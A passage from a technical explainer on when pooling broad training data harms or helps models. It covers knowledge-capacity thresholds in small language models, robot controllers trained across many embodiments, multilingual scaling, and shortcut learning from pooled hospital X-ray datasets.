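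Because a smaller share also means fewer repetitions of each biography, Gu and colleagues extended the run with a 20% share to 512 billion tokens, by which point the model had been trained on each biography about 3,000 times. Recall was still near zero, whereas about 400 repetitions had been enough for 40% recall in the run with a 40% share. The extra web text was therefore harmful in itself, and more of the original data did not undo the harm.

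Lack of storage space doesn't explain this in any simple way. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on similar biographies alone and found that a model can store about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter after training on each fact 1,000 times. At that rate, a model with 70 million parameters can hold about 140 million bits. The 320,000 biographies, at a little under 50 bits per person, need about 15 million bits, or roughly a tenth of that capacity. When the biographies made up 80% of the mixture, the model recalled 87% of the details.

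Gu and colleagues explain the result by comparing the model to someone packing a knapsack, who takes the items worth most for the space they use. Web text is practically endless, but each further bit stored about it is worth less than the one before. Suppose that with $m$ bits the lowest possible loss on web text is $C+Am^{-\alpha}$, where $A$, $C$ and $\alpha$ are constants. If biographies have a share $r$ of the mixture, one more bit about the web reduces the total loss by

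$$(1-r)\,A\,\alpha\,m^{-\alpha-1}$$

One more bit about the biographies reduces it by $rp$, where $p$ is the chance that any particular fact comes up in the biography data. This value does not fall as the model stores more people, because all the facts are equally common. A fully trained model of capacity $M$ should therefore spend its capacity on web text until the first value drops to the second, and only then begin on the biographies. If it runs out of capacity before that point, it stores no biographies at all. Setting $m=M$ gives the critical share, which for small $r$ is

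$$r_{\text{crit}}\approx\frac{A\,\alpha}{p\,M^{\alpha+1}}$$

The two-task example above has the same form. With infinitely many features, the error left after $N$ features falls roughly as $1/N$, and the share that the rare task needs falls as $1/N^2$.

Gu and colleagues tested the formula. They measured how the loss on web text fell with model size and obtained $\alpha\approx0.283$, so the minimum frequency at which a model learns a fact should be inversely proportional to its size to the power 1.283. They then trained models on 10,000 biographies that appeared at widely different frequencies, and found the frequency at which recall dropped below 80%. The measured power was 1.152, which means a model ten times as large can learn facts about 14 times as rare, compared with the predicted 19. This is good agreement for a theory that ignores everything about training except capacity.

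The theory also led to a surprising remedy, which is to cover fewer people in the biography data. This raises $p$, which the critical share depends on. Gu and colleagues trained a 410-million-parameter model, keeping biographies at 20% of the mixture while varying the number of people they covered.

| People in the biography data | Details recalled |
|---|---|
| 1,280,000 | 0.4% |
| 800,000 | 1.2% |
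| 720,000 | 39.8% |
| 640,000 | 37.5% |
| 320,000 | 23.5% |

Adding 80,000 people to a set of 720,000 eliminated almost all of the model's knowledge of everyone in the set. This is the clearest case in these experiments of broader data damaging a small model, because the share of web text and the length of training stayed the same. The experiment has only one run at each setting, so the exact number of people at which the knowledge collapses is uncertain. Learning the biographies also slightly lowered general performance. The average score on five general benchmarks was 56.3% with 640,000 people, 56.8% with the full set, from which the model had learned nothing, and 57.4% with no biographies in training.

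If a model must learn about everyone in the data, a team can restate the facts more briefly instead of discarding people, so that each fact appears more often in the same number of tokens. Gu and colleagues added compact records of name, birth date and occupation to biographies from Wikipedia. The records were equal in length to 30% of the original text, and the model learned about 20 times as many facts.

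Thresholds also appeared in models of 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. Those runs used only 20,000 and 10,000 people and lasted for 2 billion and 1 billion tokens, which is very little training for models of that size. The knapsack account assumes a fully trained model, so these thresholds may reflect the short training more than a shortage of capacity.

A threshold also makes small trial runs misleading. Engineers often test mixtures on a small model before training a large one. If a source's share of the mixture is below the small model's threshold, the model learns nothing from it and the source looks worthless, even when a larger model would learn it easily. The reverse error is more dangerous for a specialised system, because a small model may learn nothing from the data it needs most when trained on a mixture that suits a large model. Siboni and Rostami successfully transferred mixtures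 from a 32-billion-parameter model to smaller ones, but their mixtures gave every source a substantial share.

### Junk data and source tags

A year before Gu and colleagues, Allen-Zhu and Li studied how useless text affects what a model learns from useful text. One-eighth of their training tokens came from biographies that the model was supposed to learn. The rest came from biographies of 100 million other people, each of which appeared too rarely for the model to learn much from it. They trained for eight times as long as in a run without the useless text, so that each useful biography still appeared 100 times and the useless text was added without displacing any useful text.

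With the same number of repetitions, the capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of up to 20. Allen-Zhu and Li then varied the number of repetitions, the type of junk, and whether each useful biography began with a special symbol, called a *tag*.

| Repetitions of useful facts | Junk | Tag on useful text | Useful capacity, compared with 100 repetitions and no junk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 million people | No | As little as 1/20 |
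| 300 | 100 million people | No | About 1/3 |
| 600 | 100 million people | No | About 2/3 |
| 1,000 | 100 million people | No | About 3/4 |
| 100 | 1,000 people | No | Unchanged |
| 100 | 100 million people | Yes | About 1/2 |
| 300 | 100 million people | Yes | About the same |

Longer training recovered much of the loss, though less than it might appear from the table, because a model trained without junk also stores more with longer training, rising from about 1 bit per parameter after 100 repetitions to about 2 bits after 1,000. At 1,000 repetitions, the model trained with junk therefore stored well under half as much as it would have without it.

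In the control run with 1,000 junk people, junk also made up seven-eighths of the mixture but did no harm, so giving useful data a small share of the training tokens is not enough to cause the problem. Huang and colleagues' bound suggests why. A model can quickly memorise 1,000 people, after which they produce almost no error and almost no updates, but it can never learn 100 million people from a handful of mentions each, so they keep producing updates throughout training.

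The tag reduced the loss from 20-fold to twofold, even though it adds no parameters and contains no facts about anyone. Most of the damage at 100 repetitions therefore cannot have come from a lack of room in the model. The useful and useless biographies were written in the same style, and only the person's name showed which kind a biography was. The model couldn't use a name to tell them apart until it had learned the name, and the junk slowed that learning. The tag marked the difference with a single symbol from the first training step. Allen-Zhu and Li did not tell the model what the symbol meant, and they conclude that a model can learn on its own which sources are worth remembering.

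A tag would not necessarily help every small model. Huang and colleagues gave their toy networks a label for each task, and the narrow ones still dropped the rare tasks. The biographies that Gu and colleagues used look nothing like ordinary web pages, so their models could presumably tell the two apart without help, but the threshold appeared anyway. Tags seem to help when a model confuses similar sources, but they add no information when it can already distinguish the sources and cannot learn them all.

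Tags can also cause problems when a model is used. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) applies the idea to real web text by putting the site's domain name, such as en.wikipedia.org, in front of each document. Models trained only on tagged documents got worse when people used them without tags, so the method drops the tags for the last tenth of training. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found a related weakness in experiments with artificial languages. When prompts were short, models trained with tags were worse at identifying the kind of text than models trained without them. With longer prompts this disadvantage disappeared, and the models trained with tags did better on the tasks. These problems matter less for a specialised system, because its users always want the same source and engineers can attach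 the tag to every input automatically.

An experiment on forgetting also shows the difference between confusion and lack of room. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on English and Spanish and then on Spanish alone, which normally damages the English. To prevent this, they had the model generate text before the second stage, and penalised it during that stage for changing its predictions on this text. This almost eliminated the forgetting in a model with spare capacity. It could not protect a model that had already trained for so long that it was close to full, and every gain in Spanish came with a loss of earlier learning. A better training procedure can therefore remove the harm while there is room left, and size becomes the limit only when that room runs out. However, their model learned the sources one after the other. A pool of mixed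 sources already includes examples from each source throughout training, and these serve the same purpose as the generated text.

### Small models on narrow text

If broad data overwhelms small models, narrower data should improve them. Eldan and Li (2023) tested this in *TinyStories*. They observed that language models with about 125 million parameters, trained on large general collections of text, could rarely write more than a few coherent words. They asked whether English itself was too complex for such models, or whether the models were using up their capacity on the huge range of facts and subjects in the text.

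Eldan and Li had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short stories using only words that a child of three or four would understand. Models with fewer than 10 million parameters, trained on these stories, wrote several paragraphs of fluent and consistent English with almost perfect grammar. Eldan and Li also compared a 28-million-parameter model with GPT2-XL, a general model more than 50 times its size. Both had to continue a story in which Jane tastes Tom's soup and makes a face. In the small model's version, Jane complains that the soup is bitter, and Tom apologises and brings her bread and cheese. In GPT2-XL's version, Tom tells her that soup "has to be fresh like your daughter", and the passage ends with "I like my soup old and fresh!"

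This comparison is weaker evidence than it looks because the test favoured the small model. It consisted of children's stories, which made up all of the small model's training data but only a tiny part of GPT2-XL's. The models also differ in both size and training text, so the comparison doesn't meet Wang and colleagues' baseline.

The stories were simpler than ordinary text as well as narrower, so easy words might have produced the improvement. Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2025), in *Readability ≠ Learnability*, found some evidence against this. They built artificial datasets with the same structure but different levels of reading difficulty, and difficulty alone did not predict how coherent small models became or how efficiently they learned. Narrowness is the more likely explanation, and the stories are narrow. *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories* (2025) found them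 considerably more repetitive than another collection of simple stories.

Yet Eldan and Li's small models benefited from a good deal of variety within their narrow subject, as well as from the narrowness itself. When Eldan and Li simply asked for children's stories, the results were too similar to train a good model, even at the most random settings. They therefore required each story to include three words drawn at random from a list of about 1,500. Some stories also had to contain a dialogue, a plot twist or a bad ending. A team narrowing the data for a small system should be careful to keep this variety within the subject.

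### When the tasks share features

In nearly all of these experiments, learning from one source gave the model almost no help with the others. A model cannot deduce one invented person's birthday from another's, or from a web page about volcanoes, so each new fact needs its own space. Huang and colleagues made the tasks in their toy networks completely separate, so no feature was useful for more than one. Under these conditions an added source can only compete for capacity, so it is unsurprising that larger models suffer less.

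Gu and colleagues also tested two skills: calculating the slope of a line through two points and finding the largest of 30 numbers. Both showed the same sudden thresholds as facts. In the second task, a 70-million-parameter model reached 60% accuracy on new lists after seeing fewer than 3,500 different examples, out of about $10^{60}$ possible lists, so it had clearly learned a method. The thresholds are therefore not limited to memorised facts. But web pages teach a model little about finding the largest of 30 numbers, so these skills also had to compete for the model's capacity without much help from the other data.

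The harm to a small model depends on how much the sources overlap. In the two-task example, suppose the original job's strongest feature is the same as the new task's fifth. The utilities of a shared feature add up, here to $0.050+0.038=0.088$, which is enough for fourth place. A network of width 4 now keeps the feature and explains 68% of the variation in the original job, where before it explained none. If the two tasks depended on the same features in the same order, the pooled network would explain 97% of the variation in both, as much as the specialist. Overlap may be why Kumar could add thousands of finance questions to the training of a 2-billion-parameter model without measurable loss on a general benchmark, although that model may also have had capacity to spare.

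Increasing model size helps less when a source teaches something wrong for the target, such as the wrong style of answer. To find out which problem it has, a team can train a small and a larger model, each with and without the added source. If the harm shrinks in the larger model, competition for capacity is the likely cause. If the harm stays the same, the source is a more likely cause, but the thresholds that Gu and colleagues found make this harder to judge. Two models below the critical size will show the same failure, while a slightly larger one might not fail.

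## Whether larger models escape the harm: robots and languages

Different robots have much more in common than the invented facts and tasks in the controlled experiments did, and so do different languages. Two robot arms make similar movements to pick up a cup, and knowing French grammar makes Spanish easier to learn. If limited capacity causes the harm, a small model trained on many robots or languages should get worse at the ones that have plenty of their own data, and a larger model should recover the loss.

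### Nine robot arms and one controller

The controllers that O'Neill and colleagues trained take camera images and a written instruction and output seven numbers for moving the robot's hand: three for position, three for rotation and one for the gripper. All nine kinds of arm share this format, but the researchers did not align the arms' coordinate systems, and a number can stand for a position on one arm and a speed on another. Because the same seven numbers can produce very different movements, a controller has to infer from the image which arm it is driving. Pooling data from different arms therefore gives it something extra to learn, even when the tasks are alike.

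Besides Google's robot, the tests included a second arm, which had its own large dataset, called Bridge. Laboratories at Stanford and Berkeley each tested the controllers on this arm.

| Controller | Bridge, Stanford | Bridge, Berkeley | Google robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method of the dataset's creators | 13% | 13% | – |
| RT-1 (35 million parameters), that robot's data only | 40% | 30% | 92% |
| RT-1-X (same network), pooled data | 27% | 27% | 73% |
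| RT-2-X (55 billion parameters), pooled and web data | 50% | 30% | 91% |

The small network did worse on pooled data in all three tests, though the three-point difference at Berkeley could easily be chance. According to the original table's caption, the pooled network also did worse than the creators' method, but this is inconsistent with the numbers, because 27% is about twice 13%.

The same pooled network did much better on five robots with small datasets. Its average success rate was 50% higher than that of the same design trained on each dataset separately, and it beat the dataset creators' own method on four of the five robots. As with the clinic's blood-pressure records, outside data helped most where a robot had little of its own.

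O'Neill and colleagues attribute the losses to underfitting, meaning the small network could not fit such varied data. The large controller's results are consistent with this, but the two controllers differed in more than size.

### How much of the recovery came from size

RT-2-X is built on a model already trained on images and text from the web, and about half of its further training used such data too. Its design also differs from RT-1's. To find out which features mattered, O'Neill and colleagues trained several variants and gave them two harder tests on Google's robot. One test used unfamiliar objects and settings, and the other used skills that appear in the Bridge data but not in the Google robot's own data.

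| Parameters | Robot data | Past images | Web pretraining | New skills | Unfamiliar objects and settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 billion | Google robot only | None | Yes | 27.3% | 62% |
| 55 billion | All nine arms | None | Yes | 75.8% | 61% |
| 55 billion | All except Bridge | None | Yes | 42.8% | 54% |
| 5 billion | All nine arms | None | Yes | 14.5% | 30% |
| 5 billion | All nine arms | Two | Yes | 44.4% | 52% |
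| 5 billion | All nine arms | Two | No | 0% | 1% |

The first two rows are the best evidence that a large controller can learn from other robots. Both use the same network, and adding the other arms' data nearly tripled its success on new skills without measurably reducing its success on unfamiliar objects. Much of this gain came from Bridge, which contains those skills. Without Bridge, the controller still scored 15 points more than it did with Google's data alone, so the other datasets probably contributed too.

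The models in the second and fourth rows differ only in size, and the larger one did far better on both tests. But giving the smaller model two past images closed about half of the gap on new skills and most of it on unfamiliar objects. A better input therefore provided part of the benefit of the extra parameters, as memory did for the block-pushing controller.

In the last row, a network of 5 billion parameters, more than 140 times as large as RT-1-X, failed almost completely when trained only on the robot data. Size alone therefore does not explain the recovery on Google's robot, and the web data may have contributed as much as the number of parameters. Web images and text are a much broader source than eight other robot arms, so this does not support the case against breadth. But it does mean that an engineer cannot expect to fix a small controller just by enlarging it.

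The experiment did not include a 5-billion-parameter model trained on Google's data alone, so the table does not show how the effect of pooling changes with size when everything else stays the same. The large controller also has a practical drawback. RT-1 ran on a computer beside the robot, while RT-2-X was so large that the robot had to query it over a network.

### Enough capacity, and still a collapse

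If a lack of capacity fully explained the harm, a network able to control every robot in a pool should not suffer it. Abe, Osa and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Embodiment Offline Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Robot Datasets*, trained a single network to control sixteen simulated walking robots, nine with four legs, six with two and one with six. They used *offline reinforcement learning*, in which a controller learns from a fixed record of movements and the rewards they earned. The record can include bad movements, because the rewards indicate which ones to avoid. The network also received a description of each robot's body, so it did not have to infer which robot it was controlling.

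Each robot's dataset contained a million steps. In one version, all the steps came from a fully trained controller. In another, 70% came from early in that controller's training, when the robot still walked badly. The scores below are total rewards.

| Robot | Expert data, alone | Expert data, pooled | Mostly poor data, alone | Mostly poor data, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unitree Go2 (four legs) | 53.5 | 53.5 | 13.8 | 52.4 |
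| Badger (four legs) | 53.0 | 52.9 | 16.0 | 40.5 |
| Anymal B (four legs) | 49.8 | 49.7 | 48.0 | 47.8 |
| Unitree H1 (humanoid) | 54.1 | 53.4 | 54.5 | 6.0 |
| Unitree G1 (humanoid) | 79.1 | 78.8 | 78.9 | 0.9 |
| Average of all sixteen | 63.3 | 63.4 | 39.4 | 37.6 |

Pooling expert data did no harm, so the network had enough capacity to learn sixteen good ways of walking. With mostly poor data, pooling lowered the average by only 1.8 points, but the effect varied widely between robots. Four quadrupeds that had learned little on their own improved greatly when their data was pooled. The two Unitree humanoids had learned well from their own poor data but became almost useless after pooling.

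Abe and colleagues blame conflicting updates. Let $g_i$ be the change to the network's parameters that robot $i$'s data call for. The agreement between two robots is

$$C_{ij}=\frac{g_i\cdot g_j}{\|g_i\|\,\|g_j\|}$$

which is 1 when the two changes point in the same direction and negative when a small step that helps one robot hurts the other. Negative values became more common as the share of poor data rose. They also became more common as the researchers went from three similar robots to all nine four-legged ones and then to all sixteen.

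The link between these conflicts and the harm is weaker than it first appears. Abe and colleagues report a correlation of 0.815 between a robot's gain from pooling and its average agreement with the others, but they calculated it from only the six robots whose scores changed by more than 10 points. Across all sixteen robots in the same table, the correlation is about 0.28. Anymal B, for example, had the lowest average agreement of any robot but lost only 0.2 points.

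Their remedy provides better evidence. They grouped robots with similar bodies, comparing limb positions and motors as well as the number of legs, and updated the network on one group at a time. In five repeated runs on the mostly poor data, this raised the average score from 36.6 to 51.2, well above what the robots achieved when trained alone. Some of the improvement came from making more updates. When the ungrouped method made just as many, it scored 44.2, while the grouped method scored 52.0 in the same comparison. Random groups helped very little, and sorting by broad body type, such as two-legged or four-legged, made the average slightly worse. The grouped network had no more parameters than the ungrouped one, so much of the harm came from how the training combined the robots' data.

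These experiments tested only walking, in simulation. The result is also an average, so a team responsible for one humanoid would want to see that robot's own score before trusting the remedy.

### When a little broad data is worse than none

Many robotics teams first *pretrain* a model on a broad collection of data and then fine-tune it only on data from the target task. Bai, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *HEX* that this fine-tuning does not always prevent the broader data from harming performance on the target task.

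Their 2.4-billion-parameter model controls full-sized humanoid robots. For pretraining, they had 12 million frames of recorded movement from seven kinds of humanoid. They then fine-tuned the model on 100 demonstrations of carrying a basket from a bed to a table and tested it 15 times. Without pretraining on the humanoid data, it succeeded in 53.3% of trials. It never succeeded after pretraining on 10% or 20% of the data, but it succeeded in 40% of trials after pretraining on half of the data and in 86.7% after pretraining on all of it.

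A shortage of capacity would produce the opposite result, because a tenth of the data takes up less room than all of it. Bai and colleagues suggest that a small sample covers too few of the ways these robots move, so the model learns patterns that later interfere. They did not test this explanation directly, but the fall from eight successes in 15 trials to none is hard to attribute to chance. Smaller differences are less reliable. In the main comparison in *HEX*, the full system scores 73.3% on the same task, two successes fewer than the 86.7% above.

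The collapse also complicates the usual advice to try a new source on a small scale first. A team that pretrained on a tenth of this collection would have concluded that the data were harmful, which was not true of the full collection.

The identity of the sources mattered as well. Bai and colleagues pretrained separate models on different parts of the collection:

| Pretraining data | Success on the basket task |
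|---|---|
| Their own robots | 80.0% |
| Unitree G1 | 80.0% |
| Unitree H1 | 0% |
| AgiBot | 0% |
| Leju | 0% |
| Their own robots and Unitree G1 | 80.0% |
| Their own robots and AgiBot | 46.7% |
| Their own robots and Unitree H1 | 0% |
| All sources, favouring the stronger ones | 86.7% |

Adding the H1 data to the researchers' own removed every success, much as the critiques cancelled the benefit of the other exercises in Siboni and Rostami's experiments. The G1 and H1 data cover the same number of task types, so that number cannot explain the difference. The H1 recordings looked more alike and contained less combined arm and leg movement, which the basket task requires. But the Leju recordings had plenty of such movement and failed too, perhaps because they covered only five task types.

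The full mixture did well despite including all the weak sources, but Bai and colleagues had given the stronger sources more weight. It led to 13 successes, only one more than the 12 with data from their own robots. This familiar task therefore gives no clear evidence that pooling all the sources beat using one good source. Pretraining mattered more on a related task with a toy the robot had never handled, where the pretrained model succeeded in 66.7% of trials and the model without pretraining in none.

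### Which kinds of variety help a robot

Robot data can vary in the task, the scene, the robot's body and the person who guides it through the demonstration. In *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested several of these separately and found that they have different effects.

Pretraining on more varied tasks and scenes clearly improved performance. The researchers drew three equally large samples from a collection of a million demonstrations, all by the same type of robot. They pretrained a model on each sample and fine-tuned it on four jobs, such as folding shorts and pouring water. The model pretrained on a few scenes scored an average of 0.33 out of 1, and the model pretrained on the tasks most relevant to the four jobs scored 0.36. The model pretrained on a sample from every task scored 0.46, although only 59% of its demonstrations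 contained the skills that the jobs needed, compared with 71% in the sample chosen for relevance.

Variety among robots mattered less. Shi and colleagues compared two versions of one model, the first pretrained on data from 22 kinds of robot and the second on data from a single kind. Both then learned to control other robots. On a real two-armed robot, the single-robot version scored 0.43 and the many-robot version 0.38. In a simulated test with a different arm, the many-robot version was slightly ahead with 125 fine-tuning demonstrations per task, the two were level at 250, and the single-robot version led beyond that, even though the many-robot data included that arm. The two collections also differ in quality and consistency, so the comparison shows that a model can do without many robots in pretraining, but not that having many robots does harm.

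Variety among demonstrators did cause harm. Two people may guide a robot's hand along the same path at different speeds, so the same camera image appears in training with two different right answers. The image doesn't show which person was guiding the robot, and even a larger network could not infer this from it. Shi and colleagues trained a small model to predict the typical speed in each situation and adjusted the demonstrations to match. The average score rose from 0.46 to 0.53, about the same gain they had got from using 2.5 times as much pretraining data.

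Yang, Finn and Sadigh (2026), in *Data Analogies Enable Efficient Cross-Embodiment Transfer*, looked for a way to make other robots' data more useful. They gave a pretrained model 50 demonstrations from the target robot, none showing the exact task used in the test, and added data from other robots. More camera angles and more varied scenes raised success by 17 percentage points on average, while more kinds of gripper and arm raised it only from 42% to 44%.

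This makes sense if a new camera angle changes only what the robot sees, while a new gripper changes what it has to do. Seeing many grippers does not teach a model how one gripper's movements correspond to another's. Yang and colleagues therefore collected paired demonstrations, in which two robots do the same task with the same objects in the same positions, and matched the two robots' movements step by step. They replaced 40% of the other robots' data with these pairs, keeping the total amount the same. Success rose by an average of 19 percentage points in simulation and 22.5 on real robots, compared with using unpaired data alone.

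Adding pairs could also make otherwise useless data useful. With the Bridge demonstrations alone, the model failed every trial of two Bridge tasks on other robots. With pairs added, and no change to its size or design, it put a toy strawberry in a pot in up to 75% of trials and stacked blocks in up to 65%. However, a team has to collect pairs deliberately and cannot get them by downloading a larger dataset. The real-robot tests also took place in only two buildings, and it is unknown how many pairs a team would need elsewhere.

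Training on a wider variety of robots may not help the particular robot someone needs, even when it helps on average. *H-Zero* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained a simple network to make simulated robots walk, and measured how much of a test each robot completed before falling. Robots that were not in training completed an average of 20% of the test after the network trained on one humanoid, and 81% after it trained on three humanoids and a four-legged robot standing upright. The training robots completed at least 95% with every mixture except one, in which one robot completed 84%. Broader training therefore seems to have helped new robots with almost no harm to the training robots, even in a simple network. However, a robot that walks badly without falling also gets full marks, and the training gave extra weight to whichever robots were struggling.

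Adding the four-legged robot to the three humanoids helped mainly with other four-legged robots. For the eight humanoids outside the training set, the average score barely changed, from 0.75 to 0.76, but one called T1 rose from 0.48 to 0.99 and another called Adam fell from 0.85 to 0.17. Someone who only needed to control Adam would have done better without the extra data.

### Many languages in one model

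Language models have a similar problem when one set of parameters has to handle many languages. Conneau and colleagues described it in 2020, when they built XLM-R, a model for 100 languages. At a fixed model size, adding languages at first helps those with little text, because the model can apply what it learns from related languages. Beyond some number, overall performance declines, an effect known as the *curse of multilinguality*.

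*ATLAS* (2025) measures the penalty for extra languages in models of up to 8 billion parameters. It fits a *scaling law*, a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size, its amount of training text and, in this case, its mixture of languages. For multilingual mixtures, the formula's $R^2$, a measure of fit on which 1 is perfect, is more than 0.3 higher than that of earlier formulas. According to *ATLAS*, enlarging the model offsets the penalty more effectively than adding training text does.

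A simplified formula, with invented numbers, shows how this can happen. Suppose the loss on one language, in a model with $N$ parameters that covers $K$ languages and trains on $D$ tokens, is

$$L=E+\frac{A\,K^{p}}{N^{a}}+\frac{B}{D^{b}}$$

The middle term is the loss from limited capacity, which grows with the number of languages. To keep it constant when the number of languages rises from $K$ to $K'$, the model has to grow by a factor of

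$$\frac{N'}{N}=\left(\frac{K'}{K}\right)^{p/a}$$

With $p=0.15$ and $a=0.3$, a model that covers four times as many languages needs twice as many parameters. Suppose the engineers add text instead of enlarging the model. If the middle term starts at 0.30, the new languages raise it to about 0.37. Extra text reduces only the last term, which is the loss from having too little text. If that term starts at 0.10, it has to fall to about 0.03 to compensate, which takes roughly 50 times as much text with $b=0.3$. If it started below 0.07, no amount of text would be enough.

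This supports the capacity account well, and it is more systematic than anything in the robot experiments, where size, design and web data changed together. But the remedy requires more computation, and *ATLAS* describes the curse as a loss of computing efficiency that remains in multilingual training. A laboratory with enough money can make up for this loss with a larger model, but that isn't an option for a team whose translation system has to fit on a phone.

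The effect of adding languages also depends on which languages they are, not only on the model's capacity. *ATLAS* also estimates how much training on one language helps another, for 38 languages. English often helps a lot, as do languages that share the target's script or family. The help is often unequal in the two directions, like the effects between types of exercise in Siboni and Rostami's map. Two mixtures with the same number of languages can therefore affect the same target quite differently, which the simplified formula above would miss because it only counts languages.

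The amount of target data matters for languages much as it does for robots. A team that wants a model for one language can fine-tune a general multilingual model or train a new one from scratch. *ATLAS* finds that fine-tuning is more efficient for training budgets below a threshold of between 144 and 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. Above the threshold, training from scratch is better. Few languages have that much text, just as few robots have as many demonstrations as Google's.

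## Whether pooled sources remove or create misleading cues

When a small model performs worse because it lacks the capacity to learn all the pooled sources well, a larger model can often recover the loss. Extra size helps less when pooling changes which input features predict the answer, because a large network can learn a misleading feature too.

A *spurious correlation* is a link between a feature and the answer that holds in the training data but not in general. A model that relies on such a link takes a *shortcut*, and it fails wherever the link is missing or reversed. Pooling varied sources sometimes breaks these links, as supporters of broad data argue, and sometimes creates new ones, as critics argue.

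Suppose a photo collection has as many cats as dogs, and 90% of the cats but only 10% of the dogs are indoors. A classifier can be right 90% of the time by labelling every indoor animal a cat and every outdoor animal a dog. If engineers add an equally large collection in which half the cats and half the dogs are indoors, this rule is right only 70% of the time. With three such additions it is right 60% of the time, and the animals' appearance becomes a much better guide. The rule becomes less accurate because the setting is unrelated to the kind of animal in the added photos.

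Pooling can also create a misleading cue. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) illustrates this with microscope slides of tissue from two hospitals, one with a pink tint and the other more purple. In its hypothetical scenario, one hospital mainly does preventive examinations and the other mainly treats breast cancer. Within either hospital, the tint varies little between slides, so it is of little use for predicting cancer. In the pooled data, the tint separates most of the healthy tissue from most of the cancer, so a network can score well by recognising which hospital a slide came from.

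### The same scan at two hospitals

Whether recognising the hospital is a fault depends on how people use the model. Suppose 20% of the patients scanned at hospital A have a disease, compared with 2% at hospital B. An ambiguous scan favours disease by 5 to 1, meaning that scans like it are five times as common among patients with the disease as among those without. If $\pi$ is the share of patients who have the disease, Bayes' rule gives

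$$\text{odds of disease}=5\times\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

At hospital A the odds are $5\times0.25=1.25$, a probability of 56%. At hospital B they are about 0.10, or 9%. A model that recognises the hospital from the look of the scan will therefore give very different answers for the same medical evidence. If it could not recognise the hospital, and the two hospitals supplied equal numbers of scans, it would use the overall rate of 11% and give 38% for both.

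As long as the disease rates stay the same, 56% and 9% are correct, because about 56 of every 100 patients with such scans at hospital A will have the disease, and about 9 of every 100 at hospital B. An estimate of 38% would be wrong at both. A good doctor takes the same base rates into account.

Matching scans to hospitals becomes a fault when the rates change. If an outbreak raises the rate at B to 20%, the correct estimate becomes 56%, but the model still gives 9%. The reverse error occurs at a new hospital if its scanners resemble A's and its patients resemble B's, because the model gives 56% where 9% is correct. The outbreak is an ordinary label shift, so staff who know the new rate at B can correct for it. The error at the new hospital is harder to correct because it is hard to tell which training hospital the model has matched each scan to.

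Correct probabilities can also be a problem if the main aim is to find sick patients at B. Suppose the model raises an alarm whenever the probability of disease exceeds 50%. At A, that requires a scan that favours disease by more than 4 to 1. At B, it requires more than 49 to 1, so the model misses every sick patient whose scan falls short of that. A model trained only on A would apply the 4-to-1 standard at both hospitals, provided it could read B's scans equally well. Adding B's data raises the standard at B, so the model finds fewer of B's sick patients even though its probabilities become more accurate.

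The hospital matters much less when the evidence is clear. A scan that favours disease by 500 to 1 gives a 99% probability of disease at A and 91% at B, so both patients get an alarm. Such shortcuts should therefore do the most damage on diseases that are hard to see.

### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

The best-known demonstration is *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018). The researchers used chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34.2% were labelled as showing pneumonia, and from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% were. Ranking the X-rays by hospital alone gave an area under the curve (AUC, the chance of ranking a sick patient above a healthy one) of 0.861 on the combined test set.

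A network trained on data from both hospitals scored 0.931 on the combined test, but 0.805 on Mount Sinai's patients and 0.733 on the NIH's. Networks trained only on Mount Sinai or only on the NIH scored 0.802 and 0.750 on patients from the same hospital. Knowing which hospital a patient came from cannot help rank patients within that hospital, because they all share the same base rate. The higher combined score therefore came largely from telling the hospitals apart.

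Zech and colleagues built five training sets, each with 10,000 patients from each of two hospitals. In every set, 5% of patients had pneumonia, and the sets differed only in how those cases were divided between the hospitals. The researchers trained a network on each set, then tested it on new patients from the same two hospitals and on X-rays from a third hospital system, in Indiana.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUC, same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
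|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia, the better the network scored on X-rays from the hospitals it was trained on, but it scored lower in Indiana than when the training hospitals had equal pneumonia rates. If the network treats some Indiana X-rays as Mount Sinai's and others as the NIH's, it will apply different base rates to patients from a single population, which makes its ranking of them less accurate. The Indiana figures are uncertain, though, because only 39 of the 3,807 X-rays there showed pneumonia.

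The unaltered pool did no visible harm in Indiana. The network trained on both hospitals scored 0.815 there, compared with 0.725 and 0.756 for the networks trained on only one of them. These differences are also uncertain, but they suggest that a pooled model can learn a shortcut and still gain from the extra data.

### Four collections of chest X-rays

In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) examined far more combinations. They used four public collections of 100,000 to 243,000 chest X-rays, treating each as one hospital. They trained networks to give a yes-or-no answer for nine labels: seven conditions, such as pneumonia and an enlarged heart, plus "any of these" and "no finding". Disease rates varied widely, with fluid around the lungs appearing in 6% of the X-rays in one collection and 40% in another.

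For each label, the study compared a network trained on one hospital's data with the same network trained on data from that hospital and a second one. The test data always came from both hospitals, so adding the second hospital made the training data more like the test data. The study measured worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy among four groups, the patients with and without the condition at each hospital.

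The researchers tested 108 settings, combining four starting hospitals, three possible additions and nine labels, and trained three networks for each combination of label and training data. Adding the second hospital's X-rays lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 settings, or 43%. When they cut the pooled training set to the size of the single-hospital one, worst-group accuracy fell in 51% of settings. Part of the benefit in the successful cases therefore came from having more X-rays.

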